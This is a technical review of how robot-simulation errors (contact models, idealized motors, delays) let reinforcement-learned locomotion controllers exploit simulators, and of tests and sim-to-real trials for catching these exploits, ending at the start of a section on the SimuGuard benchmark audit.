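*LocoMuJoCo* (2026) offers a cross-simulator check and a real-robot mode that run the same observation and control code, which helps catch a swapped joint or a wrong unit before the robot moves. The developers trained its example, a 43-second motion on an AgiBot X2 Ultra humanoid, in MjWarp, a version of MuJoCo for graphics chips. But if the check runs in ordinary MuJoCo, it uses essentially the same contact model as the training did, and a controller that exploits that model could pass easily.

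The task and the pass mark also matter. The humanoids in *GLoRI* and *PolySim* had to copy given motions, which leaves much less room for gliding or hovering than a reward for speed does. A robot can also stay within half a metre of the recorded motion while its feet slide or a contact error helps it keep up. High completion rates on such tasks are therefore little evidence of whether a cross-simulator test would catch an exploit in a controller that was free to choose its own gait.

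The best second engine for this purpose is one that handles contact differently, even if it is less accurate. The tester should try hard constraints on a controller trained with springs. For one trained with hard constraints, MuJoCo's soft constraints are a reasonable choice, with the time step and the robot's shape varied separately. The second engine can easily be the less accurate one. In a manipulation experiment that Wong and colleagues cite, the error in an object's simulated pose was about three times as large with Bullet as with another engine, Newton, in the same simulator.

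Lei and colleagues use the second engine earlier, during training. Their system runs several simulators in parallel and trains one controller on all of them, so an exploit that works in only one engine earns less reward on average. Besides the gain in MuJoCo, the controller worked on a real G1 without further training.

The paper includes a proof that a mixture of simulators has a smaller sim-to-real gap than any single one. The proof compares upper limits on the gap rather than the gaps themselves, and it assumes that reality is closer to some blend of the engines than to the best engine alone. That assumption fails if the engines all err in the same direction. Suppose a real floor has a friction coefficient of 0.6 and three engines behave as if it were 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Every blend falls between 0.7 and 0.9, so none is better than the first engine, and an equal blend is off by 0.2 instead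 of 0.1. A controller trained on all three would pass a test in any of them and could still slip on the real floor. Adding engines with the same bias would not reveal the problem, but measuring real contacts or testing the controller on the robot could.

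## Testing the engines: conservation laws, engine comparisons and recorded impacts

Engines that produce the same result may still share an error. To find it, a tester has to compare each engine's output with an independent reference, such as a law of physics, an exact solution or a recording of a real object. These tests use simple cases without a learned controller, such as a block at rest or a cube thrown onto a table.

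### Five engines on the same scenes

In *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* (2015), Erez, Tassa and Todorov ran the same models in Bullet, Havok, MuJoCo, PhysX and the Open Dynamics Engine (ODE). They disclosed that all three of them develop MuJoCo and offered to share their code so that others could check the results.

The tests used only features that every engine supported, so all joints were hinges and the only collision shapes were spheres, capsules and flat ground. The four scenes were a robot hand gripping a capsule, a humanoid that fell over and wriggled, a five-link chain swinging in a plane, and 27 capsules dropping onto the floor.

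To test conservation laws, they took away the ground and gravity so that the humanoid floated like an astronaut. Its motors could still bend its limbs, but nothing outside pushed on it, so its linear momentum *p* and angular momentum *L* should have stayed constant:

$$p = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad L = \sum_i \left(r_i \times m_i v_i + I_i\,\omega_i\right)$$

Here *mᵢ* is the mass of body part *i*, *rᵢ* and *vᵢ* the position and velocity of its centre, *Iᵢ* its inertia and *ωᵢ* its rate of rotation. When the motors, joint limits and self-collisions were switched off as well, the kinetic energy should also have stayed constant. Any drift in these quantities is simulator error, and a tester can measure it without knowing the correct path.

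A different engine did best on each quantity. MuJoCo with a Runge-Kutta integrator had the least energy drift, by orders of magnitude. ODE did very well on the astronaut's angular momentum because of how it handles the forces that arise from rotation. The gaming engines did best on linear momentum. They store the position of every body separately, whereas MuJoCo stores joint angles. Their linear momentum even drifted less at longer time steps, presumably because fewer steps leave fewer rounding errors.

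PhysX and Havok ignored Coriolis forces, which arise in rotating bodies, and this made them more stable but less accurate. Erez and his co-authors considered the 2015 versions of both engines unsuitable for robotics work that needs accuracy.

A robot that touches the ground and uses its motors conserves none of these quantities, so the team also measured each engine's consistency across time steps. They ran each engine at a time step of 1/64 millisecond, short enough to leave very little integrator error, and used the result as that engine's reference. From points along the reference, they ran short simulations at longer time steps of up to 32 milliseconds and averaged how far the bodies strayed from it. They kept these simulations short because contact makes the motion chaotic.

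Halving the time step roughly halves the error with an Euler integrator and, if the motion is smooth, cuts it about sixteenfold with a fourth-order Runge-Kutta integrator. Contacts change velocities abruptly, and Runge-Kutta did not seem to help in the three scenes with contacts.

MuJoCo was the most consistent engine in every scene, often by orders of magnitude, while PhysX and Havok were the least consistent. Speed depended on the scene. MuJoCo calculated 14,500 steps per second for the humanoid, compared with 9,100 for ODE, but for the falling capsules ODE calculated 23,700 and MuJoCo 3,600. Erez and colleagues conclude that each engine does best on the kind of system its developers built it for. They built MuJoCo for jointed robots and the other engines for games.

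The grasping scene produced the largest differences. The hand kept hold of the capsule at time steps of up to 16 milliseconds in MuJoCo, 2 in PhysX, 1/4 in ODE and 1/32 in Bullet. Havok has no result because the team could not get a joint controller to work in it. The team doubled the time step from one run to the next, so each limit is accurate only to within a factor of two.

Consistency tests compare an engine only with itself, so they can miss errors in the physics. An engine with gravity set to 5 m/s² could score perfectly, and it would also pass the astronaut test, which turns gravity off. A contact model that gives the wrong friction at every time step is perfectly consistent too.

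### Three rules of contact, and which solvers relax them

*Contact Models in Robotics*, by Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, measures contact models against physical rules instead. The first rule is non-penetration, or the Signorini condition, which is the gap-or-force rule of hard contact. The second is Coulomb's limit on friction, and the third is the maximum dissipation principle:

$$|f_t| \le \mu f_n, \qquad f_t = -\mu f_n\,\frac{v_t}{|v_t|} \;\text{ when sliding}$$

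Coulomb's limit by itself allows a friction force that is weak or points to the side. The maximum dissipation principle requires a sliding contact to lose energy as fast as the limit allows, so friction acts at full strength and directly against the motion.

Solving for all three at once is hard, and most engines relax at least one.

| Contact model | Used in | Non-penetration | Coulomb's limit | Maximum dissipation |
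|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction pyramid | Bullet, ODE, PhysX | Kept | Relaxed | Relaxed |
| Convex cone | MuJoCo, newer Drake | Relaxed | Kept | Kept |
| RaiSim's model | RaiSim | Kept | Kept | Relaxed |
| Full problem | Some research solvers | Kept | Kept | Kept |

Drake and RaiSim are simulators built for robotics. The table describes the models in their pure form, but in practice MuJoCo's friction does not always reach maximum dissipation, according to the simulator's documentation.

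Le Lidec's team slid a simulated cube across a plane, where they could calculate the correct energy loss exactly. With the friction pyramid, the cube veered off its straight path. With the convex cone, it bounced slightly and its energy was far from the calculated values. RaiSim's model came closer but removed too little energy, and only solving the full problem closely matched the calculation.

However, an engine can solve the right equations badly. When the team put a 1,000 kg cube on top of a 1 g cube, the solvers that handle one contact at a time failed to converge within the permitted 10,000 passes, and the cubes moved unrealistically. This happened even to a solver for the full problem.

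The team wrote its own version of every solver, so the results may not match those of the released engines. The team had to reconstruct RaiSim's solver from the published description because RaiSim's code is closed.

### A block that should not move

Anyone with a simulator can test its friction by placing a block on a 25-degree slope with a friction coefficient of 0.5. The block should stay still as long as the tangent of the slope angle is below the friction coefficient, which here means up to 26.6 degrees. After the block has had a second to settle, any movement measured over the next ten seconds is an error in the simulation.

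In a soft contact model, the block may creep. *From Compliant to Rigid Contact Simulation* (2024) shows how to soften any contact rule by adding a term proportional to the contact force. With this term in the sliding direction, friction acts on the block only while it moves, as happened with the feet on the ETH group's penalty floor. Le Lidec's team found the same effect with a four-legged robot standing in place under a sideways push. Softening the contacts along the ground removed dry friction, and the feet no longer came to rest.

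MuJoCo's contact formula gives an estimate of the speed. For a block with a single point of contact, the acceleration without contact is *g* sin θ down the slope. The desired acceleration is −*bv*, because the model damps sliding but has no spring to pull the block back to where it started. At a steady speed, the total acceleration is zero:

$$0 = -d_{\text{imp}}\,b\,v + (1-d_{\text{imp}})\,g\sin\theta \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = \frac{1-d_{\text{imp}}}{d_{\text{imp}}}\cdot\frac{g\sin\theta}{b}$$

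With an impedance of 0.95 and a damping *b* of 105 per second, both close to MuJoCo's defaults, the block creeps at 2.1 mm/s, or about 2 cm in ten seconds. A block on four corners creeps more slowly because the corners share the load. Raising the impedance to 0.99 cuts the speed to about a fifth.

Creep is recognizable by its constant speed, whereas a block with too little friction accelerates. If someone had entered a coefficient of 0.4 by mistake, the block would be moving at 0.6 m/s after one second. In an engine that solves contacts in repeated passes, slow sliding can also mean that the solver stopped too early. In that case, using more passes, for example 200 instead of 10, should reduce the sliding.

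The time step does not appear in the formula, so the block creeps at the same speed in the reference run and in every comparison run, and a consistency test would not detect the creep. An energy balance would not detect it either, because friction removes the energy the block loses as it descends, just as in ordinary sliding.

A second run should use a slope slightly too steep for the block to stay still. On a 30-degree slope, the block should accelerate at 0.66 m/s². In a four-sided friction pyramid of the kind Le Lidec's team describes, friction along the diagonal is √2 times too strong and would hold the block still on slopes of up to 35 degrees. The tester should therefore repeat this run with the slope facing different directions.

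At 2 mm/s, a foot slips about a millimetre in a half-second step, which hardly matters for walking. An impedance of 0.5 with the same contact time constant would let it slip about a centimetre.

### A cube thrown 550 times

An engine that passes the slope test applies the friction coefficient correctly, but the coefficient may not match the real surface. To check that, the tester needs measurements from the real world. In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa used recordings of 550 throws of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They simulated each throw in Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet, starting from the cube's recorded initial position and velocity. The Drake version they used modeled contact as a nonlinear spring and damper.

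An automatic search tuned each engine's friction, stiffness and damping to bring the simulated throws as close as possible to the recordings in both position and orientation. The time step was about 0.7 milliseconds, and shorter steps did not improve the match.

The last column of this table is the steepest slope on which each fitted friction coefficient would hold a block.

| | Mean position error | Mean rotation error | Friction coefficient | Steepest slope |
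|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 1.4 cm | 16.5° | 0.10 | 5.7° |
| Bullet | 1.5 cm | 16.5° | 0.36 | 19.8° |
| MuJoCo | 2.5 cm | 21.7° | 0.22 | 12.4° |
| Real cube | – | – | 0.18 | 10.2° |

The real cube's friction coefficient comes from tilting the surface, a physical version of the slope test. Drake matched the throws best with about half the measured friction, and Bullet with twice the measured friction. The fitted values apparently compensate for other errors in each model. If a developer tuned Bullet to these throws, the simulated throws would be realistic, but the cube would stay still on slopes almost twice as steep as it should.

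MuJoCo's impacts were softer than the real ones. They lasted longer, had lower peak forces and removed energy more slowly. The researchers could correct this for a single throw by adjusting the damping, but no change of settings reduced the average error over all 550 throws.

In Drake and Bullet, by contrast, the cube bounced too little. This usually made little difference, because the real cube left the table at only about an eighth of its impact speed. Occasionally, though, the simulated cube slid where the real one bounced and landed on another face. These throws explain why the rotation errors vary so much, with a standard deviation of about 20 degrees.

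All three engines failed to reproduce certain throws accurately. The researchers found no property that clearly distinguished these throws from the others, but noted that many involved an edge or corner striking the table with friction.

They also used 22 recorded jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot. They started each simulation just before landing, applied the torques measured at the real motors and compared the first 50 milliseconds of motion around the impact with the recording. Replaying the torques kept the controller's reactions out of the comparison. They tested only Drake and MuJoCo, because Bullet had no built-in way to represent the inertia of Cassie's motors and gearboxes. Both engines reproduced the vertical motion of the pelvis well.

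The errors were largest when Cassie landed on the back of its feet. The simulated robot then twisted more than the real one. Acosta, Yang and Posa suggest this is because a real foot touches the ground over an area and can resist twisting, while both engines use contact points that cannot.

A wide range of settings matched the jumps about equally well, which the researchers take as a sign that developers don't need to identify contact parameters very precisely. The jumps offer little support for this in the case of friction, because Cassie's feet hardly slipped and almost any coefficient would have fit. A controller trained with an inaccurate coefficient could still learn to slide.

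Replaying measured torques doesn't suit every task. *Impact-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2024) covers robots that strike objects while feedback control stays on, so the controller alters the speeds after the impact. The method therefore gives the controller the speeds that the simulation predicts and measures how much the feedback has to correct them afterward. Less correction means the prediction was more accurate.

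### What developers test and publish

Dongho Kang and Jemin Hwangbo, who develop RaiSim, published a benchmark that compares it with Bullet, ODE, MuJoCo and DART. They use a rolling test for friction, a bouncing test for elastic collisions and a scene with 666 balls for hard contact. They also check energy in an elastic version of the ball scene, and both energy and momentum in tests of a simulated ANYmal.

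When developers compare their own engine with others, they know best how to set up their own, and they also choose the scenes. This is a reason to give more weight to tests in which their engine did worse, such as the one in which MuJoCo was slow to simulate capsules.

Newton is an open-source engine from NVIDIA, Google DeepMind and Disney Research. NVIDIA's *Newton Physics* lists conservation of mass and momentum among the laws that an accurate robot simulation has to follow. This is a goal, so users who want to know how far momentum drifts at their own time step still have to measure it. According to NVIDIA's *Newton Physics Backend*, Isaac Sim users can switch between Newton and the simulator's other engine before they start a run, which makes it easier to compare the two engines. For example, they could put the same block on the same slope in both.

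After fixing a fault, developers can also save the scene that triggered it as a regression test, which runs automatically after every later code change and fails if the fault returns. Tests with contact should be short, often a single time step, so that harmless numerical differences don't grow large enough to make them fail.

A good set of regression tests also includes cases whose results should not change. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* shows that its correction for a false contact in PhysX removed the false contacts and left four real ones unchanged. Without the check on real contacts, an engine that had stopped detecting contacts altogether would have passed.

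### Why an engine can pass and still have exploits

Tests like these sample ordinary motion, whereas training searches for whatever scores best. If an engine simulates 550 throws correctly, we can be 95% confident that its fault rate for throws of that kind is below about 0.5%. If footfalls had a fault rate that high, ten million footfalls in training would include more than 50,000 faulty ones.

Averages can hide the same problem. A simulated floor might return too much energy in one landing out of a hundred and slightly too little in the other 99, and still return slightly too little on average. A controller that learns to land in the one favorable way gets the extra energy every time.

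Le Lidec's team also tested the simulated quadruped Solo-12 with a conventional controller that repeatedly plans its next movements. On flat ground with good grip, the robot's speed was almost the same under every contact model. On slippery ground with bumps of about 10 cm, the speeds soon diverged. Testing only on flat ground would therefore have missed how much the choice of model mattered.

A test can also miss faults that occur only with shapes it leaves out. Erez's team used only spheres, capsules and flat ground, so their tests could not have caught the corner fault that launched Sims's jumpers or the wheel-edge fault that pushed Marot's skater. Edges and corners also caused errors in many of the throws that all three engines got wrong.

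Trained controllers can supply better test scenes. A developer could save the positions and velocities from the highest-scoring runs, restart the engine from them with the motors off, and check energy and momentum over the next few steps. These scenes would include the unusual contacts that arose in training, but only for the controllers trained so far. A new reward or a different robot could expose another fault.

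## From simulation to real robots: motor models and randomized physics

A physics engine can pass every test with cubes and slopes, and training in it can still produce a gait that no robot can perform, because those tests leave out the motors. When Acosta, Yang and Posa simulated Cassie's landings, they supplied torques measured on the real robot. Those measurements aren't available during training, so the simulator has to predict each motor's torque. The simplest assumption is that the motor immediately delivers whatever torque the controller requests.

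*Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* describes neglected motor effects as a primary reason why controllers that look stable in simulation often fail on hardware. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) also attributes most of the sim-to-real gap to motor behavior and communication delays.

### A motor with no limits

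A spinning motor also acts as a generator. It produces a voltage that opposes the battery and rises with speed, so less current flows and the torque drops. For a simple DC motor,

$$\tau = \frac{K\,(V - K\omega)}{R} = \tau_0\left(1 - \frac{\omega}{\omega_0}\right)$$

where *V* is the battery voltage, ω the speed, *R* the resistance and *K* a constant of the motor. The torque is τ₀ at standstill and zero at the speed ω₀.

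Suppose a motor's stall torque τ₀ is 60 newton-metres and its no-load speed ω₀ is 20 radians per second. At 18 radians per second, the real motor delivers 6 newton-metres, or 108 watts. An idealized motor with a fixed limit of 60 newton-metres can deliver ten times the torque and power at that speed. A simulated robot that pushes off with its motors at this speed can jump far higher than the real one. A gait that depends on the extra torque is a simulator exploit, even if the physics engine computes every contact correctly.

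The checks from earlier sections can miss an unrealistic motor model. The energy balance counts whatever work the simulated motors do as valid input, a shorter time step doesn't change the motor model, and a cross-simulator test helps only if the second simulator has a better one.

Delay causes a different problem, because controller settings that are stable in a simulator without delay can make a real joint oscillate. Suppose a controller pulls a joint toward a target angle with stiffness *k* and damping *d*. If the joint has angle *q* and velocity q̇, a reading that is *T* seconds old gives roughly *q* − *T*q̇. The error adds a torque of *kT*q̇ in the direction of motion, so the effective damping is about *d* − *kT*. With *k* at 40 newton-metres per radian and *d* at 0.5 newton-metre-seconds per radian, a delay of 10 milliseconds reduces the damping to 0.1. A delay of 20 milliseconds makes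 it −0.3, and the joint shakes harder and harder.

Real motors also lose torque to gearbox friction, and they heat up. The heat in the windings grows with the square of the current, so doubling the torque roughly quadruples the heat. A robot may be able to produce its peak torque for a moment but not for a whole run. An idealized motor never overheats, so a simulated robot can hold a deep crouch forever.

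### The Minitaur, 2018

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, were among the first to train a running gait in simulation and use it on a real robot without further training. They trained the gait in PyBullet for Ghost Robotics' Minitaur, a small quadruped with eight motors.

Bullet's default motor calculates the torque that will make the joint's angle and speed satisfy the required relation at the end of the time step. A real motor controller can use only the current angle and speed. At high gains, the simulated motor can therefore stay stable while a real one oscillates. With the default motor and no delay, the simulated Minitaur learned a slow walk, but the real one fell over immediately. Tan's team suspected that the default motor had too much damping. If so, at least one of the motor model's errors slowed the simulated robot, so the fall alone is poor evidence of an exploit.

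Researchers took a Minitaur robot apart to measure and weigh its parts, and they replaced the simulator's default motor model with the formula for an ideal DC motor. Controllers that worked in simulation still made the real robot sink down or fail to lift its feet. The formula assumes that torque rises in proportion to current, but in a real motor it levels off at high currents, so they added a curve to the model to reproduce this. To measure the delay, they sent a motor a brief pulse and timed how long the resulting movement took to show up in the sensor readings. The delay was 3 milliseconds for the microcontroller that ran the motors and usually 15 to 19 for the computer that ran the neural network.

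With these changes, the controller learned to gallop without an example to copy. For the trot, the team supplied a simple rhythm, and the controller learned to balance during training.

| Gait | Speed in simulation | Speed on the robot | Hand-tuned gait on the robot | Power, learned and hand-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallop | 1.34 m/s | 1.18 m/s | 1.21 m/s | 189 W and 290 W |
| Trot | 0.50 m/s | 0.60 m/s | 0.56 m/s | 72 W and 93 W |

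The gallop was 12% slower on the robot than in simulation, but the trot was 20% faster. Performance on a real robot can therefore be worse or better than in simulation, and the size of the gap doesn't measure how much of a simulated score comes from an exploit.

To find out what each change contributed, the team trained 100 trotting controllers for each condition and ran the three with the highest simulated reward three times each on the robot. This is a demanding test because choosing controllers by simulated reward also favors those that benefit from the simulator's errors.

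Controllers trained in the original simulator performed badly on the robot, and adding random shoves during training did not help much. Controllers trained with shoves in the improved simulator did about as well on the robot as in simulation. When the simulator lacked either the motor model or the delay, the controllers failed on the robot.

Controllers that received the motor angles as well as the body's tilt and rotation scored higher in simulation but worse on the robot than those that received only tilt and rotation. Tan and colleagues believe that with more inputs, the robot more often encounters combinations that did not occur in training. Using the smaller set of sensors with randomized physics gave the best results, with all nine runs covering more than three metres without a fall.

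### Sprinting at the limit of the motors

A slow trot rarely takes a motor near its top speed, but a sprint does. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*, trained BlackPanther2, a 36.5 kg quadruped, with a more exact limit on what its motors can do:

$$(N\omega L\,i)^2 + (R\,i + N\omega\psi)^2 \le \left(\frac{0.95\,V}{\sqrt{3}}\right)^2$$

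Here *i* is the current that produces torque, ω the motor's speed, *N* its number of magnetic pole pairs, *L* its inductance, *R* its resistance, ψ the strength of its magnets and *V* the supply voltage. The second bracket is the simple DC motor model again. The first is a voltage that the current induces as the motor turns. It uses up part of the supply voltage, and simpler models ignore it.

Tao's team trained otherwise identical controllers with three motor models and tested all of them in MuJoCo with realistic limits. The controller trained with the full formula reached 12.4 m/s, and the one trained without the formula's first bracket reached 11.7 m/s. The third was trained with a simple rectangular limit, which allows full torque at speeds where the real motor can produce little. It reached 11.0 m/s, and its body pitched and rolled about 21% more by the team's measure.

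According to Tao and colleagues, the third controller had learned to exploit torque that the motors cannot deliver. When the limits cut off that torque, the robot lacked power and began to rock. This explanation fits the results, but the comparison was made in simulation, and it gives only one speed per model, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. On the real robot, the final controller reached 11.65 m/s on concrete and 13.2 m/s on a treadmill, where it faced no headwind.

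The robot's outdoor speed was 6% below its simulated speed. For two other quadrupeds in the team's comparison, the differences were 32% and 39%. For KAIST Hound, whose developers also included torque-speed limits in training, it was 9%. *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Shin, Song and colleagues, 2023) gives 6.5 m/s as the real Hound's top speed, but Tao's team lists that figure as the simulated speed. These comparisons suggest that accurate motor limits reduce the gap between simulated and real speeds, though the robots and running surfaces also differed.

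Robots that don't sprint can use a simpler limit. In *Booster Lab* (2026), developers measured the torque-speed curves of a humanoid's motors and took a torque limit and a speed limit from the bend in each curve. For the knee, these were 60 newton-metres and 12.57 radians per second. The resulting limit is also a rectangle, but its corner lies on the measured curve, so the real motor can produce every combination of torque and speed inside it. However, the controller never learns to use the higher speeds available at lower torque.

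### Learning the motor from recordings

Some joints are too complicated to model with a formula. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) describes a neural network trained on recordings from the ANYmal robot to predict the torque each command would produce. The simulator then used this network for all 12 joints. A review, *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026), credits such work on motor models with letting controllers go directly from simulation to hardware.

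ANYmal has sensors that measure torque at its joints, but most commercial robots don't. Fey, Margolis and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation* with a Unitree B2 quadruped that carried a 6.8 kg arm. The arm has harmonic drives, compact gearboxes with uneven friction and lag, so even motor current gives a poor estimate of joint torque.

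They wanted the robot to throw a ball as far as possible. Such a reward leaves the movement open, and a controller can earn more by swinging the simulated arm in ways the real gearboxes cannot follow. The team's answer was the Unsupervised Actuator Net (UAN), a small network that corrects the simulated torque instead of predicting the real one:

$$\min_{\delta\tau}\;\bigl\lVert f_{\text{real}}(s,\tau) - f_{\text{sim}}(s,\tau+\delta\tau)\bigr\rVert$$

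The functions *f* give the joint's next state in reality and in simulation, *s* is its current state, τ is the commanded torque, and δτ is the correction.

The team recorded data while driving the real arm with square waves, sine waves and random commands. The waves took about 50 seconds per joint, and the random commands took another five minutes. The simulator then started from a recorded state and replayed the recorded torques for 20 seconds. Every 5 milliseconds, the network took the last 100 milliseconds of position and velocity errors as input and added a correction. Nobody knew the right correction, so the team trained the network with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the simulated joint angles matched the recorded ones. All the arm's joints shared one network, which gave it more data and made it harder to memorize the quirks of a single recording.

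The team then trained throwing controllers for the arm alone, bolted to a fixed base, under six versions of the simulator. The controller from the unmodified simulator swung wildly on the real arm and never threw the ball. Two kinds of randomized training also produced unstable movements. Another method fitted friction and inertia to the recordings, and a fifth predicted torque from motor current. Both produced promising throws in simulation, but these transferred less well to the real arm. The UAN controller threw farthest on the real arm and had the smallest difference between simulated and real distance.

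The complete robot threw a 100-gram ball about 20 metres, slightly farther than in simulation. It lifted a 10-pound dumbbell above its body and held it for over five seconds, though the arm alone could not raise a 5-pound dumbbell with simple joint movements. It pulled a cart for ten metres against 113 newtons of friction, but only half a metre against 230 newtons. These results also depended on rewards and training stages designed for each task, so the fixed-arm comparison is better evidence for the UAN itself.

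Fey and colleagues interpret the poor transfers as controllers exploiting errors in the simulated arm. This interpretation best fits the methods that threw well in simulation but worse in reality. The controller trained in the unmodified simulator may also have exploited these errors, but ordinary instability could also cause a wild swing.

Developers can also use such recordings to fit a physical model of each joint instead of training a network. In *Towards bridging the gap*, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) hang the robot in the air, because unmeasured contact forces would distort the fit, and move its joints for 20 to 60 seconds. They then estimate the inertia, damping, friction and angle offset of each joint, plus one delay for the whole robot, which makes 49 parameters for a robot with 12 joints. Their controllers walked on more than ten different robots without any randomization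 of the joint physics. However, a fit made in the air can't detect a faulty contact model, so a simulated robot with perfect motors could still learn to glide across a badly modeled floor.

### Domain randomization as an average

Domain randomization takes the opposite approach to measuring everything. The developer varies the simulator's physical parameters during training so that the controller cannot depend on one setting. Training then looks for the controller π with the highest average score:

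$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\bigl[J(\pi,\xi)\bigr]$$

Here ξ is one set of parameters, *p* is the distribution it comes from, and *J* is the score. Tan and colleagues drew a new set at the start of each trial. Mass ranged from 80% to 120% of the measured value, inertia from 50% to 150%, delay from 0 to 40 milliseconds, and floor friction from 0.5 to 1.25. They used narrower ranges for parameters they had measured than for those they had only estimated.

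A simulator with just two equally likely settings, A and B, shows which exploits this removes. The scores are invented.

| Behavior | Score in A | Score in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound gait | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Exploit that needs setting A | 18 | 1 | 9.5 |
| Exploit that works in both | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Exploit in A, sound gait in B | 18 | 10 | 14 |

Training in setting A alone would favor the exploit that depends on A, such as a bounce that works only at one exact floor stiffness. Adding setting B lowers the exploit's average score below the sound gait's, but only slightly. If the exploit scored more than 19 in A, its average would still be higher. Adding more settings makes such a narrow exploit less likely to outscore the sound gait.

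The exploit in the third row uses an error that both settings share, so averaging has no effect on it. The idealized motor is this kind of error. If a developer varies its strength from 80% to 120%, it delivers between 48 and 72 newton-metres at a speed where the real motor delivers 6, so every sample is far too strong. Fey's arm had the same problem. The team had randomized its friction, inertia and control gains, but no combination reproduced the behavior of the gearboxes.

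The case in the last row requires a controller that can tell the settings apart. A network with access to recent sensor readings can often infer the friction or the mass from how the robot has just moved, and developers encourage this because it helps the robot adapt. The same ability would let the network use an exploit whenever the setting allows it. Tan's best controllers received only the current tilt and rotation, which made it hard for them to change their behavior to suit the setting.

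Randomization also reduces performance. In Tan's simulated tests, controllers trained with it performed more consistently across settings but had a lower average reward. Controllers trained without it had a higher peak reward but could do much worse when the body's inertia changed. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend using randomization only where necessary.

### Planners trained without legs

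Motor models, recordings and randomization are all ways to make the simulated legs more useful. *Rethinking Sim2Real* (Truong, Rudolph and colleagues, 2022) instead left the legs out of the simulation. A quadruped with a depth camera had to navigate to a point in a building it had never seen. A planner chose the direction and speed once per second, and a separate controller moved the legs.

The team trained some planners in a dynamic simulation, where Bullet calculated leg movements and contacts 240 times per second. They trained others in a kinematic simulation, which moved the whole robot to where the chosen speed would take it, or kept it in place if the move would cause a collision. They then tested the planners on Spot, a Boston Dynamics robot with its own walking controller. Each kind of planner made 15 runs through an office lobby.

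| Training | Success in simulation | Success on Spot | Commands per run | Near-collisions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic, Habitat simulator | 60% | 40% | 107.9 | 41.2 |
| Dynamic, iGibson simulator | 20% | 67.7% | 76.8 | 12.9 |
| Kinematic, Habitat simulator | 93.3% | 100% | 26.4 | 3.1 |

The second figure on Spot is probably a misprint, since ten successes in 15 runs would be 66.7%. The other kinematic planners also succeeded in every run, but 15 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 18%.

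Truong and colleagues attribute the result partly to speed, since the kinematic simulation ran so much faster that its planners learned from about ten times as many steps, and partly to the dynamic planners adapting too closely to inaccurate physics. The first reason has strong support. In a simulated comparison using another quadruped, the kinematic planners' success rate was 12 percentage points higher, even when the test used simulated legs and the dynamic planners had trained for more than twice as long.

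As evidence for the second reason, the team points out that dynamic planners did much worse when moved from one simulator to the other, with success dropping from 49.8% to 22.3% for one robot. But both simulators use Bullet, so different contact physics is not an obvious explanation. On Spot, the dynamic planners commanded low speeds and often got stuck near obstacles. The team thinks this was partly because the simulated legs had been unstable at high speeds, while Spot's were not. The planners had thus learned to avoid a simulator error rather than exploit it.

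Physical detail helps if it is accurate enough and doesn't slow training too much, so the result does not mean that crude physics is better in general. Navigation could be learned without simulated legs because Spot already had a walking controller. Truong and colleagues accept that a walking controller still needs a high-fidelity simulator, since it has to learn from the contacts that a kinematic simulation leaves out.

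The team recorded 6,000 differences between Spot's commanded and actual speeds, and added similar random errors to the kinematic training. This helped more than simulating the legs, raising a score that combines success with the directness of the path from about 83% to as much as 88.8%.

### What a hardware trial can show

A successful trial shows that a controller works on one robot with the floor, battery and speed tested, but exploits may still have raised its score in simulation. The Minitaur galloped well on real ground, but it ran 0.16 m/s slower than in simulation, and a simulator error could account for some of that difference.

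A failed trial on a real robot, like a failure in a second simulator, can have more than one cause. Hardware adds possibilities such as a late sensor reading or a worn gearbox.

Identifying an exploit can require testing the same controllers in simulation and in the real world, as it did with the wall-sliding navigation agents that Wong and colleagues mention. In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), Kadian, Truong and colleagues scanned a real room, copied it into the Habitat simulator, and ran nine navigation controllers on the same routes in both, for a total of 405 runs in each. Almost all the controllers succeeded nearly every time in simulation, but their success in the room varied widely. The correlation between the two success rates was only 0.18.

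The team traced much of the mismatch to sliding. The real robot stopped at walls, but the simulated robot slid along them, which let it cut corners. The simulator also measured each step as a straight line, even when the line passed through a wall. When the team switched sliding off for the simulated tests and left the controllers unchanged, the correlation rose to 0.844. The team chose this setting from 22 combinations because it gave the best match for these nine controllers, so it might predict new ones less well.

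The results also help separate learned dependence on sliding from the benefit it gives any controller that bumps into a wall. Three of the controllers had trained with sliding on and six with it off. In a larger set of simulated buildings, switching it off for the test lowered the average path score of the three by 0.27, compared with 0.17 for the six.

The same method works for motors. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) describes a trial of two controllers for a small robot, trained with the same reward and settings and differing only in the simulated motor. Each controller makes ten seven-second runs on the robot, and the researchers compare distance and drift.

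After a failure, a developer can also add the real robot's limits to the simulator one at a time. If the simulated robot falls with the torque-speed limit but stays upright with the measured delay, the controller depended on torque the real motors can't produce. As with a shorter time step, further training with the limit shows how much of the score the controller can recover without the error.

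## Auditing a benchmark step by step: SimuGuard, 2026

Changing one simulator setting at a time can also explain a single failed run, provided everything else stays identical. A team at Tsinghua University built a tool for this, SimuGuard, and describes it in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*. The robots in the study are arms that pick up and put down objects, and the artifacts mostly lowered the controllers' scores, so few of them could count as exploits. The case is still useful for locomotion because the team traced artifacts from a single time step to a benchmark score.

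A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a script that checks whether each attempt succeeded. Most of the experiments use RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of 50 tasks for two-armed robots. It runs on SAPIEN, a simulator built on PhysX, with a time step of 4 milliseconds. The team mainly tested two neural-network controllers. LingBot-VA predicts future video together with its actions, and HyVLA turns images and a written instruction into actions.

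### A can that left its basket at 22 m/s

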